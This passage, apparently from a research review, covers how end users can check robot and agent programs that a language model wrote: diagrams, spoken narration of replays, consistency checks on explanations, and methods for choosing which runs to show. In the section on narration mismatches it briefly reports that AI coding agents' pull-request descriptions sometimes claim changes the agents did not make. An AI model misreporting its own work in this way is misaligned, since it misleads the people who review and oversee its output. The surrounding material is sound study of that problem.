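Twenty people, half of whom had never programmed, used both this system and a version that replaced the drawings with a paper map. Nineteen preferred the drawings, and the median score on a standard usability questionnaire was 74 out of 100 with them and 64 without. Several said they could see immediately when the robot had misunderstood them. All 20 completed every task with both versions, and completion times did not differ significantly. The tasks were too easy to test whether the drawings prevent errors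 that would otherwise go uncorrected. Some participants also missed details because they did not know which icons they could click, which is a risk for any diagram that shows details only after a click.

GenComUI makes its drawings from the conversation, and the model writes the program only after the user has confirmed the task. The user therefore approves the model's interpretation of the request. If the model then makes a mistake in the code, the drawings will not show it, and the user would have to find it by testing the robot.

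Drawing on a map would still help with the error that is hardest to see in the soccer diagram. The program for the lure already calculates how likely the avatar is to run to each part of the field. If clicking "move to the side" opened a picture of the field shaded by those probabilities, a player could see that the region near the goal was as dark as the region near the teammate. The picture would be generated from the code, so it would show that the constraint had been dropped even if no description mentioned it.

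Another way to avoid a mismatch is to make the picture itself the program. In *Robo-Blocks*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) had novices build robot behaviour from blocks that fit together on the screen, and the robot runs exactly what the blocks specify. A language model turns the user's story into a list of goals, with hints about which blocks to use. The blocks cannot misrepresent the program, but four of the 14 participants were unable to program a task because a hint relied on an ability that the robot lacked. One hint, for example, required an hourly alarm when no timer block existed.

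Users of Robo-Blocks also have to assemble the program themselves, and so far the programs are fixed scripts that do not react to what people do, whereas a tactic such as the lure consists mostly of reactions. Sato and colleagues suggest tree diagrams or network graphs for work that branches, and these would resemble a decision-flow diagram. The usability scores don't help in choosing between these designs, because Cocobo, GenComUI and Robo-Blocks all scored between 72 and 74 on the same questionnaire, with different tasks and robots.

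### Keeping large diagrams readable

The soccer diagrams describe one player, and everyone else appears only in the preconditions. A diagram for a whole team could become very large. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) looked for a compact way to summarise groups of simulated robots that each make their own decisions. Each node in their diagrams shows a completed task and the robots that did it, and an arrow means one task had to come before another. If no path of arrows connects two tasks, their order is unknown.

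For nine robots and seven search-and-rescue tasks, such a diagram had eight nodes. Separate graphs for each robot, drawn with an earlier method, had 534 in total. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because each small diagram covers a single run. The 534 nodes cover a hundred runs, each of which produced a different diagram under the new method.

In a test with 20 people, Boggess and colleagues found that participants gave more right answers about which robots did what and in which order with the new summaries (4.25 out of 6 on average) than with the separate graphs (3.1). The summaries were a table of robots and tasks and a list of ordering rules, both made from the new diagrams, which participants did not see. Words and a table did better here than a picture resembling a flowchart, the opposite of the highway result. This is probably because the highway text gave the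 same rules as the tree in a less convenient form, while the table showed directly how the robots worked together, which readers of the separate graphs had to piece together.

Boggess and colleagues shorten their diagrams in two ways, only one of which loses no information. That one is to delete any arrow that the others imply. If task A comes before B and B before C, an arrow from A to C adds nothing. Deleting such an arrow from a decision-flow diagram would be a mistake. Suppose the avatar can go from waiting to dribbling and then to shooting, and also straight from waiting to shooting. The direct arrow is a separate branch, and without it the player would think that the avatar always dribbles before shooting.

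The other way is to show only what happens often. The participants saw the three most frequent plans from a hundred runs. This is sensible for someone who wants to know what the robots usually do, but someone checking a program also needs to see the rare branches, which replays are also likely to miss.

Merging duplicate nodes would remove the redundancy in the soccer diagrams, but it can create paths that the program does not have. For example, a tactic might include two passes to the same teammate, one early on, before the avatar runs towards the goal, and one at the end, before it stops. If the software merges them into one node, two arrows leave that node, and the avatar appears able to stop after the first pass. The player might then report an error that exists only in the diagram.

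Kim and colleagues propose grouping nodes into larger units, though they note that nobody has yet worked out how software should choose the groups. In the lure, for example, replacing the last wait, the pass and the shot with a single node called "finish the attack" would shrink the diagram from five nodes to three. But a program without the shot would then look exactly like a program with it, so the grouping would hide the kind of error that the full diagram was good at exposing. Grouping the run and the first wait as "get the ball at the side" would hide whether the avatar breaks off its run when the ball arrives early or finishes the run first.

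A group is safest to close once the player has looked inside and found everything correct. The software could then leave it closed while the player checks the rest, and open it again if a later repair changes anything in it.

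## Adding narration to a replay

A replay shows where the avatar runs and what it does with the ball, but not which precondition made it act. For example, a player who sees the avatar pass back cannot tell whether the program checked the lane to the teammate or the distance to the defender. Narration can give the reason. In the soccer system, the model writes the spoken lines into the program. Other systems record the run and have a language model describe it. In both cases the commentary is fluent but can differ from what the program does.

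### Lines written into the program

The soccer library includes a command called Speak. Kim and colleagues instruct the vision-language model to add Speak lines throughout the program, each giving the reason for the step it accompanies. When a run reaches one of these lines, the simulation pauses while a text-to-speech model reads it aloud. The player hears each reason when it applies, and the defender gains no advantage over the avatar during the narration.

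In the lure, the player first hears that the avatar is moving to the side to draw the opponent away and receive a pass. The player then hears "Wait until you control the ball" and "Check if you can pass back to your teammate or shoot". The last line is "Lane to teammate is clear, pass back" before a pass, or "Lane to goal is clear, take the shot" before a shot.

Each line of narration has a fixed place in the code, so hearing it proves that the program has reached that place, even if the wording is wrong. Programmers use print statements for the same purpose. When a player comments on a replay, Kim and colleagues add the narration to the transcript of the comments, which helps the model find the part of the program that the player means.

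The player also hears the same sentence in every run, whether the defender is two metres away or ten, so the narration hides a wrong threshold just as the diagram's labels do. It doesn't explain a deadlock either. The player hears "Check if you can pass back to your teammate or shoot" and then silence. A timer on each wait could trigger one more line after several seconds, listing the preconditions that are still false.

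### Narration written from a robot's records

*I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents RONAR, a system that narrates the work of a household robot with wheels and a single arm. The language model GPT-4o writes the narration from the robot's camera images, joint readings and current place in the task plan, and the robot's program contains no spoken lines.

A robot records far more than anyone would want to hear about. With one frame every 0.2 seconds, an average run in Wang and colleagues' data had about 1,018 frames. RONAR therefore narrates only selected frames, which it calls key events, and it finds them as follows:

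1. For each frame, it measures how much the camera image is changing and how much the robot's base, camera and arm are moving.
2. It expresses each measurement in standard deviations above the average for that task and ignores anything below average.
3. It adds up these values from frame to frame. When the total passes a threshold, the current frame becomes a key event and the count starts again from zero.
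4. It also makes a key event of every frame in which the robot moves to a new step of its plan.

Wang and colleagues set the threshold at 80, so a robot whose frames score 4 each produces a key event roughly every four seconds. This threshold reduced a run to about 30 frames on average, and in 62% of failures at least one of those frames fell within 1.5 seconds of the failure. Using only changes of step would have kept 12 frames and captured 57% of failures, so the measurements of movement added about 18 frames and raised the capture rate by five percentage points. With a threshold of 5, the system kept 251 frames and captured 74% of failures.

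A failure that falls between key events may still appear in the narration, because its effects can last, as when a dropped cup stays on the floor. But the method handles deadlocks poorly. A robot that stands still adds nothing to the total and never moves to a new step, so it produces no further key events. The narration would also stop for an avatar stuck in front of a defender.

For each key event, the system writes three summaries:

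- The environment summary lists nearby objects with their distances and positions, such as a stool 0.93 metres in front of the robot and to the left of a sofa.
- The internal summary turns sensor readings into words. An arm at 19% of its full extension becomes "My arm is mostly retracted and not moving much."
- The planning summary gives the task, the steps of the plan, the current step and the outcome of each earlier one.

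The user chooses how much of this to hear. Alert mode covers only what needs attention. Info mode describes the robot's surroundings, state and plan in a few sentences without numbers or the names of parts. Debug mode includes everything. Info mode is the natural choice for an end user, but it leaves out the numbers, which are the only place a wrong threshold would show up.

To avoid repetition, the language model also receives everything it has narrated so far. Wang and colleagues write this as

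nₜ = LLM(Nₜ₋₁, sₜ | m)

where nₜ is the new piece of narration, Nₜ₋₁ is all the earlier narration, sₜ is the set of summaries for the current key event and m is the mode. The model can then leave out what the user already knows and continue smoothly from the previous sentence. The drawback is that an early mistake becomes part of the material for every later sentence.

Because this narration comes from records of the run, it can include events that nobody foresaw. In one recording, the robot's arm caught on a chair outside the camera's view, and the narration mentioned that the arm was extended and that something might obstruct the robot's path. But the records show only which step the robot has reached, not which test moved it there. If a language model narrated the soccer avatar's replay this way, the records would include the pass but not the reason for it, so any explanation would be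 a guess.

Some of RONAR's design comes from *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023), which also summarised a robot's records at three levels: what its sensors detected, what happened at key moments, and what the scene looked like at the end of each subgoal. A language model then checked the subgoals one by one. If the robot had missed one, the model searched the earlier events for the cause. If the robot had met them all but the task had still failed, the model looked for a mistake in the plan, such as putting a pot on one burner and switching on another.

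Human evaluators accepted 88% of REFLECT's explanations when the robot had failed to carry out its plan and 84% when the plan itself was wrong. These figures come from simulations in which the system had perfect information about the objects and a description of what success would look like. No such description exists for a player's tactic. Subgoals taken from a faulty program would leave out the same conditions as the program, and the tests that RAPID derives from a demonstration can leave them out too.

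### When the words and the code disagree

In the soccer system, nothing forces a spoken line to match the test that leads to it. Suppose that the model had written this version of the pass, given here in simplified code:

```
def precondition2():
    return distance(user, opponent) < 5

if precondition2():
    do Speak("Lane to teammate is clear, pass back.")
    do Pass(teammate)
```

The first two lines define the precondition, which is true when the opponent is less than five metres from the avatar. The other three make the avatar speak and pass whenever the precondition is true. The quoted sentence is only text for the computer to read aloud, so the program would run the same way with any other sentence in its place. The table shows what a player would see and hear.

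| Defender | Lane to the teammate | What the avatar does | What the player hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | Clear | Passes | The lane is clear, which is true |
| Close | Blocked | Passes into the defender | The lane is clear, which is false |
| Far away | Clear | Shoots or keeps waiting | Nothing about this lane |
| Far away | Blocked | Shoots or keeps waiting | Nothing about this lane |

A close defender and a clear lane usually go together, so the narration will be true in most runs where the avatar passes. If the defender is close and still blocks the lane, an attentive player can notice that the narration doesn't match the scene. The error is harder to notice when the defender is far away and the lane is clear, because the avatar should pass and doesn't, but the player hears nothing false.

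*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which deals with language models' explanations of their own answers, defines an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict behaviour in related situations. That definition also fits this example. A player who believes the spoken line learns what the program was supposed to do, and so expects a pass whenever the lane is clear and no pass when it is blocked. This prediction fails whenever the defender is close and blocking the lane, or far away with the lane clear.

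The same doubt applies to the real program for the lure. The excerpt that Kim and colleagues print defines the precondition for having the ball but not the preconditions for passing and shooting. The narration is the only evidence that those two check whether the lanes are clear.

Narration can also match the code and still leave an error unnoticed. In the program without the condition about staying near the teammate, an accurate line of narration about moving to either side of the field would repeat the player's instruction almost word for word. A player who meant "to the side, but near the teammate" could easily read the same meaning into the narration.

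People tend to read a program's stated purpose into its code. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginners worked out results from a description of a task and then from code that a language model had written for it. Of the 32 participants, 29 at least once gave the same result both times although the code produced something else. Only three said that they had assumed the code would work as described. Unlike end users, these participants had the code in front of them. Explanations can also do harm. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), Kaufman and Murali found that programmers judged assertions less accurately with poor comments than with good ones, and more confidently with poor comments than with none.

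None of these studies measures how often the spoken narration in a replay disagrees with the code. The nearest figures come from pull requests, which are proposed changes to software with a written description. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five AI coding agents and found a clear mismatch between description and code in 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Among the mismatches the researchers classified by hand, the most common type, at 45%, was a description of changes the agent had not made. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also reports that agents' descriptions generally fit their changes.

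These results are reassuring only about gross errors. Gong and colleagues' automatic score is based on whether the description is long enough for the size of the change, whether the files it mentions changed, and whether it suits the type of task. A description that confused a clear lane with a nearby defender would pass all three checks. In *DocPrism*, Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2025) looked for incorrect statements in software documentation and estimated that at least 11% of functions had them.

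A safer method is to generate the spoken line from the test itself. Software could combine the condition's name, its limit and the current value into a sentence such as "The opponent is 3 metres away, which is less than 5, so pass." This needs no language model and cannot contradict the code, and the user hears the threshold. The sentences would be clumsy, though, and long when a destination depends on several conditions.

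A language model could make such sentences more natural if it worked from the program's own data. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) gives some support for this. There, a language model with access to a robot's internal information explained failures more accurately than a vision-language model without it. In one experiment, adding definitions of unusual terms raised accuracy from 78.8% to 92.4%. In an early trial, though, the language model mistakenly took a green apple in the robot's records as a sign that a "greenish mug" was there too.

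### Checking an explanation before the user hears it

Software can also test an explanation and withhold it if it fails. Nazari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Explanations for Program Synthesizers*, did this for the names of functions. Their synthesiser, DreamCoder, produces correct but strange-looking code with names such as g1 and g2, and a good name would tell the reader what each function does. Their system finds and checks a name in four steps:

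1. It runs the program on the user's examples and records what goes into the function and what comes out. For one function, the list 2, 7, 1 gave 7, and the list 9, 2, 7, 1 gave 9.
2. A language model proposes a name from the code and these records, in this case "findLargestElement".
3. A second language model, which sees only the name and the types of input and output, writes a new function to match.
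4. The system puts the new function into the program in place of the old one and runs the user's examples again. If the results are still right, it accepts the name. Otherwise it starts again with another name, up to 20 times.

Nazari and colleagues tested several versions of this system on 344 functions, using an early OpenAI model. They counted a name as accurate if its spelling was close enough to a name chosen by an expert. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

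| Version | Accuracy of the names shown | Functions that got a name | Right names per 100 functions | Wrong names per 100 functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 24% | 82% | 20 | 62 |
| With recorded inputs and outputs | 60% | 97% | 58 | 39 |
| With the check as well | 82% | 42% | 34 | 8 |
| With repeated attempts, naming the simplest functions first | 79% | 76% | 59 | 17 |

Almost all of the gain in correct names came from the recorded inputs and outputs. The check mainly removed wrong names, but it also removed many correct ones. In one run it rejected 82 correct names and let 25 wrong ones through. The check may still be worthwhile, because a wrong name can be worse than none. When Nazari and colleagues asked student programmers to explain the code, some sensed that a misleading name did not fit and trusted it anyway.

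The check is only as thorough as the examples. For "findLargestElement", the second model wrote a function that starts from zero and looks for anything larger, so it gives the wrong answer for a list of negative numbers. None of the examples contained such a list, so the function passed. The name was right in this case, but a wrong name can also pass if none of the examples expose the mistake.

A similar check could work for the spoken lines in the lure. A second model would receive only the sentence "Lane to teammate is clear" and write a precondition from it. If the real precondition tested the distance to the defender, the two versions of the program would behave differently whenever the defender was close but blocking the lane. The player's two demonstrations might not include such a case, but the system can generate new situations. It could run both versions in hundreds of them and look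 for any where the avatar acts differently. Those situations would also be good ones to replay for the player.

More recent work has extended the idea and found limits to it. *From Reading Code to Reading Spec* (2026) describes whole collections of code in plain language, has a model rebuild the code from the descriptions, and runs the existing tests on the result. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), which translates sentences into formal logic and back, points out that the two formal versions can agree and still both misrepresent the original sentence. *claimcheck* (2026) cites a comparison on mathematical statements in which translating there and back scored 0.65 on F1, against 0.85 for the other method. F1 combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of errors that are found.

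Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, look for contradictions instead. They test a language model's explanations of what was wrong with a program and how the correction fixes it. Their method, MetaReJ, makes five variants of the faulty program that contain the same bug in different code and five that behave differently. The model explains how to fix each variant, then judges whether each new explanation also applies to the original program. It should answer yes for the variants with the same bug and no for the others. If more than half of its answers are wrong, MetaReJ flags the original explanation.

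Two annotators, with a third for disputed cases, had judged 1,756 such explanations by hand and found 69% of them incorrect. The explanations came from systems that run on CodeLlama 13B and GPT-4o, so the share may well be lower with current models. On average, 92% of the explanations that MetaReJ flagged were wrong, compared with 69% if it had flagged every explanation. It caught 64% of the wrong ones. If a model consistently justifies the same mistake, it produces no contradictions, and MetaReJ does not flag its explanation.

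When Nguyen Tung and colleagues replaced the model that had written the explanation with a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, to look for the contradictions, overall performance fell for all three repair systems. These methods can at best establish that an explanation fits the program, so the narration could pass every check even if the player's program lacks the condition about the teammate.

### Finding a known failure with and without narration

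Wang and colleagues tested whether narration helps people work out what went wrong in a recording. They chose four recordings of the robot trying to put a cup in a sink. Each contained exactly one failure: two occurred while the robot was moving around, one while it was handling the cup and one while it was looking for something. The 24 participants, many of them aged 18 to 24, had varied experience with robots but mostly did not know this one. They used four interfaces:

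- the video from the robot's camera
- the video with graphs of all the sensor readings
- the video with the key events and the robot's current step, but no narration
- the same display with narration in alert and info modes

Every participant watched all four recordings, each with a different interface. Each participant had a different one of the 24 possible pairings of recordings with interfaces, so no interface benefited from easier recordings. Participants first typed when they thought the failure had occurred. The interface then showed them the true time, and they explained the failure in one or two sentences. Three robotics experts judged the explanations, and a supervisor timed both tasks with a stopwatch.

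People were significantly faster with narration than with the plain video. The effect on accuracy is less clear, because Wang and colleagues report both that people were more accurate with the narrated interface than with the others and that their accuracy was similar with the plain video. The cautious reading is that narration saved time without reducing accuracy. Graphs of sensor readings did not improve accuracy over the plain video, so more information alone was not enough to make people more accurate.

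The narrated interface also had key events and a display of the current step, either of which could have saved time compared with the plain video. The comparison with the interface that lacked only the narration is therefore the fairest test of narration. Wang and colleagues report an advantage for narration there too, but they had only 24 answers to each question for each interface, six for each recording.

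Narration probably helped most when the picture left something out. In the recording where the arm caught on the chair, most participants thought the robot had failed to find the sink. The narration mentioned the extended arm. For a soccer player, the missing information is the precondition, and narration helps only if it reports the precondition correctly.

The study tested whether people could locate and explain a failure they already knew about. Participants were asked when the failure had happened, so they did not have to decide whether anything was wrong. Every recording contained a failure, so the researchers could not count false alarms or see whether reassuring narration leads people to overlook a problem. Participants could also explain the failure without having found the right time themselves, because the interface gave it to them just beforehand.

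The failures also differed from most mislearned behaviour. When a robot catches its arm on a chair, anyone can agree that it has not done what its program was meant to do. But the avatar in the faulty lure runs to a spot beside the goal exactly as its program directs, and RONAR's records would show a completed step.

### What the soccer players thought of the narration

All 20 players told Kim and colleagues that the narrated replays were easy to follow, compared with 16 for the decision-flow diagram. One said the narrations and demonstrations made it easy to understand "what the avatar got from me". Another found it intuitive to mark the field and "identify where there were errors". The only complaint about the wording came from a semi-professional player, who found "recycle the attack" unclear. The phrase is soccer jargon for passing back to restart an attack, so even an expert may not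 know the terms a model uses.

The players' agreement shows that the lines were understandable, not that they were true. "Lane to teammate is clear, pass back" is equally easy to follow whether the program tests the lane or the distance to the defender. Kim and colleagues planted no errors in the programs, so they could not tell how many the players missed. They also had no group that watched the replays without narration, so they could not tell how much the narration contributed.

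Recent research on robots that explain themselves often measures people's opinions too. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), a robot guide dog gives its blind or visually impaired user spoken explanations such as "Chair on left, moving right", and the researchers measure satisfaction and trust. Trust is a reasonable aim when the robot works well, but for someone checking a new program, high trust in a faulty one would be a bad result.

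The soccer players scored the programs on a checklist after watching three narrated replays. If the narration persuaded a player that a bad pass was a good one, the program's score went up. Even a large increase in scores after feedback could therefore mean either that the programs had improved or that the players had missed their remaining errors. The average score rose by about seven percentage points, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

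## Choosing which runs to show

Kim and colleagues showed each player three replays of the program, and a fourth if the player still saw problems. The software drew the starting situation of each replay at random, so the faults a player could see depended partly on luck. Software could instead pick the runs most likely to expose a fault, or let the player ask for particular ones.

### The chance of seeing a fault

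Suppose that a fault appears in a share p of all runs. One random run misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them shows the fault is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Three runs have about a 49% chance of including a fault that occurs in 20% of runs, and about a 14% chance of including one that occurs in 5%. For a 95% chance, a player would have to watch 14 runs in the first case and 59 in the second.

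Players can also overlook a fault that is on the screen. If d is the chance that a player notices the fault in a run that shows it, p in the formula becomes p × d. The table compares a player who always notices the fault with one who notices it half the time.

| Share of runs with the fault | Caught in three runs, d = 1 | Caught in three runs, d = 0.5 | Runs for a 95% chance, d = 1 | Runs for a 95% chance, d = 0.5 |
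|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 58% | 5 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 49% | 27% | 14 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 14% | 7% | 59 | 119 |

This calculation assumes that a player has an independent chance of noticing the fault in every run, which may be too optimistic. A player who never thinks about the distance to the teammate will overlook the fault every time. If half of all players never notice and the other half always do, only 24% will catch the fault with p = 0.2 after three runs, and no number of runs can raise that figure above 50%.

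Nobody knows p or d for the soccer programs, but the formula shows which faults three replays could plausibly catch. In the invented figures for the lure without the condition about staying near the teammate, the avatar ran towards the goal in about half of the runs. At least one of three replays would show this 88% of the time, so a player who didn't catch the fault probably saw it but didn't recognise it as one. Most players would never see a fault that appears in one run out of twenty. The fourth replay would raise the chance of seeing it only from 14% to 19%, and it went to players who had already found something wrong.

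Three replays that show no faults are also weak evidence that a program is correct. Even a player who notices everything in them can rule out, with 95% confidence, only faults that appear in more than 63% of runs.

The value of p depends on the situations the software generates. In the printed program for the lure, the teammate starts two to four metres in front of the player and the opponent five to ten metres behind. If a fault appears only when the opponent starts twenty metres away, p is zero and no replay will show the player the fault.

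### Moments when the choice of action matters

Most research on choosing runs deals with agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards and penalties as they act. Such an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, is often a neural network, so people have to judge it by its behaviour. But a viewer who watches everything the agent does may give up or stop paying attention before anything important happens. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that sits in traffic for an hour.

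Their algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, looks for moments when a wrong action would be costly. It relies on the agent's Q-values. Q(s, a) is the future reward that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. The importance of a state is the difference between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

If a driving agent expects a reward of 10 for leaving the highway at the right exit and 2 for driving past it, the importance is 8. If it expects 10 from one city street and 9.5 from the next, the importance is 0.5. In Amir and Amir's experiment with agents that play a version of Pac-Man, the algorithm made its summaries as follows:

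1. It ran the agent through 50 simulated games and calculated the importance of each state the agent reached.
2. It kept a list of the five most important states. When it found a more important one, it dropped the least important from the list.
3. Around each state on the list it cut a clip of 40 consecutive states, ten of them after the important one, so that viewers could see what led up to the decision.
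4. It left a gap of at least 50 states between clips to keep them from overlapping.

The five clips can still be nearly identical if the most important moments resemble one another. A second version of the algorithm therefore compares each new state with the most similar state on the list and replaces the listed state only if the new one is more important.

Participants watched summaries of agents that differed in skill and chose one to play on their behalf. They picked the better agent significantly more often after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips than after watching random clips or the opening clips of a game. The HIGHLIGHTS version with more varied clips improved their choices further.

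Choosing the more skilful of two players is easier than finding out what is wrong with one of them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that measuring a state's importance as the best action's value minus the worst's favours situations in which the agent could do very badly. If three of Pac-Man's four possible moves are fine and the fourth is fatal, the state counts as very important even though almost any agent would choose a safe move. Some later versions subtract the second-best action's value instead, which would give this state a low score.

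A program like the lure has no Q-values. Software could estimate something similar by simulating the pass and the shot many times from the same moment and comparing how often each leads to a goal. But this requires a measure of success, and a player teaching a tactic cares about more than goals. HIGHLIGHTS also takes its values from the agent being examined. If the agent has learned the wrong values, the ranking of moments by importance will be wrong too, and the clips may leave out the moments that would expose the agent's mistake.

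### Runs on which two programs differ

HIGHLIGHTS makes a separate summary for each agent. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, argue that two capable agents may therefore appear alike, because both do the right thing at the most critical moments. Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, looks for moments when the agents would act differently:

1. One agent plays while the software checks, at every step, what the other would have done.
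2. When the two choices differ, the software lets the second agent continue on its own for a few steps and records both continuations.
3. The second agent then returns to the point where they parted and follows the first again.
4. After ten games the agents swap roles, because the one that leads determines which situations come up.
5. The software ranks the disagreements and shows the top five, with both agents on the screen at once.

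The ranking compares the final states of the two continuations, scoring each state by the sum of both agents' estimates of how good it is. A disagreement about whether to overtake on the left or the right ranks low if both cars end up in equally good positions.

Amitai and Amir asked 74 people to pick the better of two agents at Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. They drew the pairs from three agents with average scores of 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. For every pair, people who saw the agents' disagreements chose correctly significantly more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips. Some people in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because a single clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs.

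In a second experiment, 45 people judged which of two driving agents gave higher priority to a particular goal, such as keeping its distance from other cars or staying in the bottom lane. A few unrepresentative clips could mislead people under either method. One agent, trained to keep its distance, happened to be in the bottom lane in all of its HIGHLIGHTS clips, and many viewers drew the wrong conclusion. In another comparison, the disagreement clips showed an agent driving fast in an empty lane, which made keeping its distance look like a low priority. People's confidence did not differ significantly between the methods in either experiment, so the more misleading clips did not make them noticeably less sure of their answers.

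A soccer player has two programs to compare once the system has attempted a repair. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested which runs best show whether such a change has helped. Participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the software chose the trained policy that best matched them from a small collection. The new policy could be worse than the old one, and the researchers told participants so. One group received only a notice that the agent had changed. The other groups saw the old and new policies side by side on one of three boards:

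- the board on which they had given their corrections
- a board chosen at random
- the board on which the two policies' scores differed most

People who saw the board with the largest difference were significantly better at telling whether the change had helped, especially when it had made things worse. Replaying only the situation that the user complained about can miss damage that the repair caused elsewhere. The soccer players whose repairs deleted branches would have needed to see runs that used those branches.

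Solomon and colleagues could find the most revealing board because every action had a known score, such as four points for a blue ball and minus three for stepping in lava. A soccer tactic has no such score, but software could still look for starting positions from which one program passes and the other shoots, and show the player both runs.

The same idea can help before there is a finished program. *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer et al., 2015) describes software that looks for a "distinguishing input", on which programs that fit the user's examples produce different outputs. For Alice's photo collection, this could be a photograph in which she is not smiling. The program that recognises Alice leaves her face clear, and the program that looks for smiles blurs it. Once she chooses between the two results, the system can discard every program that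 disagrees with her choice. If each question eliminates half of the candidates, six questions are enough to narrow 64 programs to one.

Mayer and colleagues had users answer questions about entries in the data they wanted to process. In another interface, users browsed the alternative programs. Users made significantly fewer errors with each interface, with no difference in the time they took. They felt slightly more confident with the questions.

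To use this method, the soccer system would have to ask the model for several programs instead of one. Suppose only one of ten programs includes the condition about staying near the teammate. Software could run all ten, find a run in which the other nine send the avatar to the goal, and ask the player whether that is acceptable. The player would watch only that run, even if the software had simulated thousands. If two programs behave differently in only one run out of 200, a thousand simulated runs will include at least one such case more than 99% of the time.

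But the method can only generate questions about differences between the candidates. If all ten programs leave out the distance to the teammate, no question will cover it. This could easily happen when one model writes them all from the same transcript, because it may make the same mistake each time.

### Runs that the user asks for

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users search for the behaviour they want to see. They choose from menus how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. The system records the agent in simulation, labels each frame with simple facts and stores the result in a library. In a driving simulation, the facts include which lane the agent's car is in and whether it is behind another car. The system needs no information about how the agent makes decisions.

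The researchers first let people type their requests, but many were too vague for software to use. "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log", for example, does not specify how long. Menus avoid this problem and still allow 30,000 queries in the driving simulation. A current language model could probably convert most typed requests into queries, but the duration it assigned to "takes time" might not be what the user meant.

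The software translates each query into linear temporal logic over finite traces, a formal language for describing how things change during a sequence of limited length. Suppose that a user wants to see the car start in lane 1 behind another car, stay behind a car and finish in lane 4. The query becomes

(lane-1 ∧ behind) ∧ X (behind U lane-4)

The symbol ∧ means "and", X means "from the next frame" and U means "until". In the first frame, the agent must be in lane 1 and behind a car. From the next frame on, it must stay behind a car until it is in lane 4. A clip does not match if the agent briefly has an open road ahead, even when the clip starts and ends correctly.

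To find matching clips, the software turns the formula into a small machine that reads a recording frame by frame and stops at the end of a match. A reversed version then reads backwards from there to find the beginning. The search took about 0.2 seconds on average, less time than building the machine or making the videos.

People without training in logic could use the menus. Amitai and colleagues recruited 40 members of the public, excluded two who finished suspiciously fast, and had the rest match queries with videos and descriptions. After about ten minutes of instruction, roughly 90% chose the correct answer from four options on four of the six questions. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring what was supposed to happen between the start and the end.

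Amitai and colleagues then tested whether queries help people find the cause of a fault. The participants were 13 graduate students who had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning. Eight used queries, and five could watch up to 40 HIGHLIGHTS clips, ordered by importance. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and from then on it tried to crash. The researchers told participants about the crashing and showed them two videos of it. Participants suggested what might trigger the change, then used the queries or clips to check their ideas and settle on one answer.

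An answer earned three points for the exact trigger, one for a partly correct trigger and none for an unrelated one. The initial suggestions could also earn two points if they listed the exact trigger among several possibilities.

| | Queries (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for initial suggestions | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score for final answer | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Named the exact trigger in the end | 4 | 1 |
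| Average number of videos watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

Final scores were better with queries, but the groups are too small to show that queries caused the difference. Five of the 13 people found the exact trigger. If the system they used had no effect, at most one of those five would be in the HIGHLIGHTS group about 32% of the time by chance.

The comparison is also difficult because the HIGHLIGHTS group started with higher-scoring ideas, which left the query group more room to improve. However, four of the five people in the HIGHLIGHTS group included the exact trigger in their initial suggestions, and three of those four abandoned it for a vaguer answer. This suggests that they could think of the right explanation but had no good way to test it.

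One participant used queries to run such a test. They suspected the combination of lane 2 and a car below, asked for clips that began that way and saw the car lose control. They then asked for clips with a car below in any lane, and later for lane 2 alone, which showed that the lane by itself was not enough. Someone with a fixed set of clips can't make these comparisons unless the set happens to include the right ones. A participant in the HIGHLIGHTS group complained that even a hundred videos would not help, because they needed a way to refute their idea.

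These students resemble developers more than soccer players. They knew how learned agents can fail, and an experimenter sat with them throughout. They also knew that there was a fault and what it looked like, so this study, like the one of RONAR's narration, did not test whether users would detect a fault on their own.

### When the user does not know what to ask

Queries help only users who already suspect something. A player who never thinks about the distance to the teammate will not ask for runs with the avatar far away. The menus must also include the right facts, which an expert chooses in advance. Three of the eight people who used queries came up with explanations that were not suggested by anything they had seen. One such explanation involved the car's speed, which was not in the menus.

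A search that finds nothing can also mislead. If a player asks for runs in which the avatar shoots and gets none, the program may have no instruction to shoot, or the library may contain no run in which the lane to the goal was clear. The player could tell which only if the system reported how often the lane was clear in the library's runs.

Amitai and colleagues suggest that users watch HIGHLIGHTS clips first to get an impression of the agent, then use queries to investigate whatever seems odd. This fits their study, in which people with HIGHLIGHTS clips had better initial ideas and people with queries were better at checking theirs. But the sample is too small to establish whether the clips caused the better ideas.

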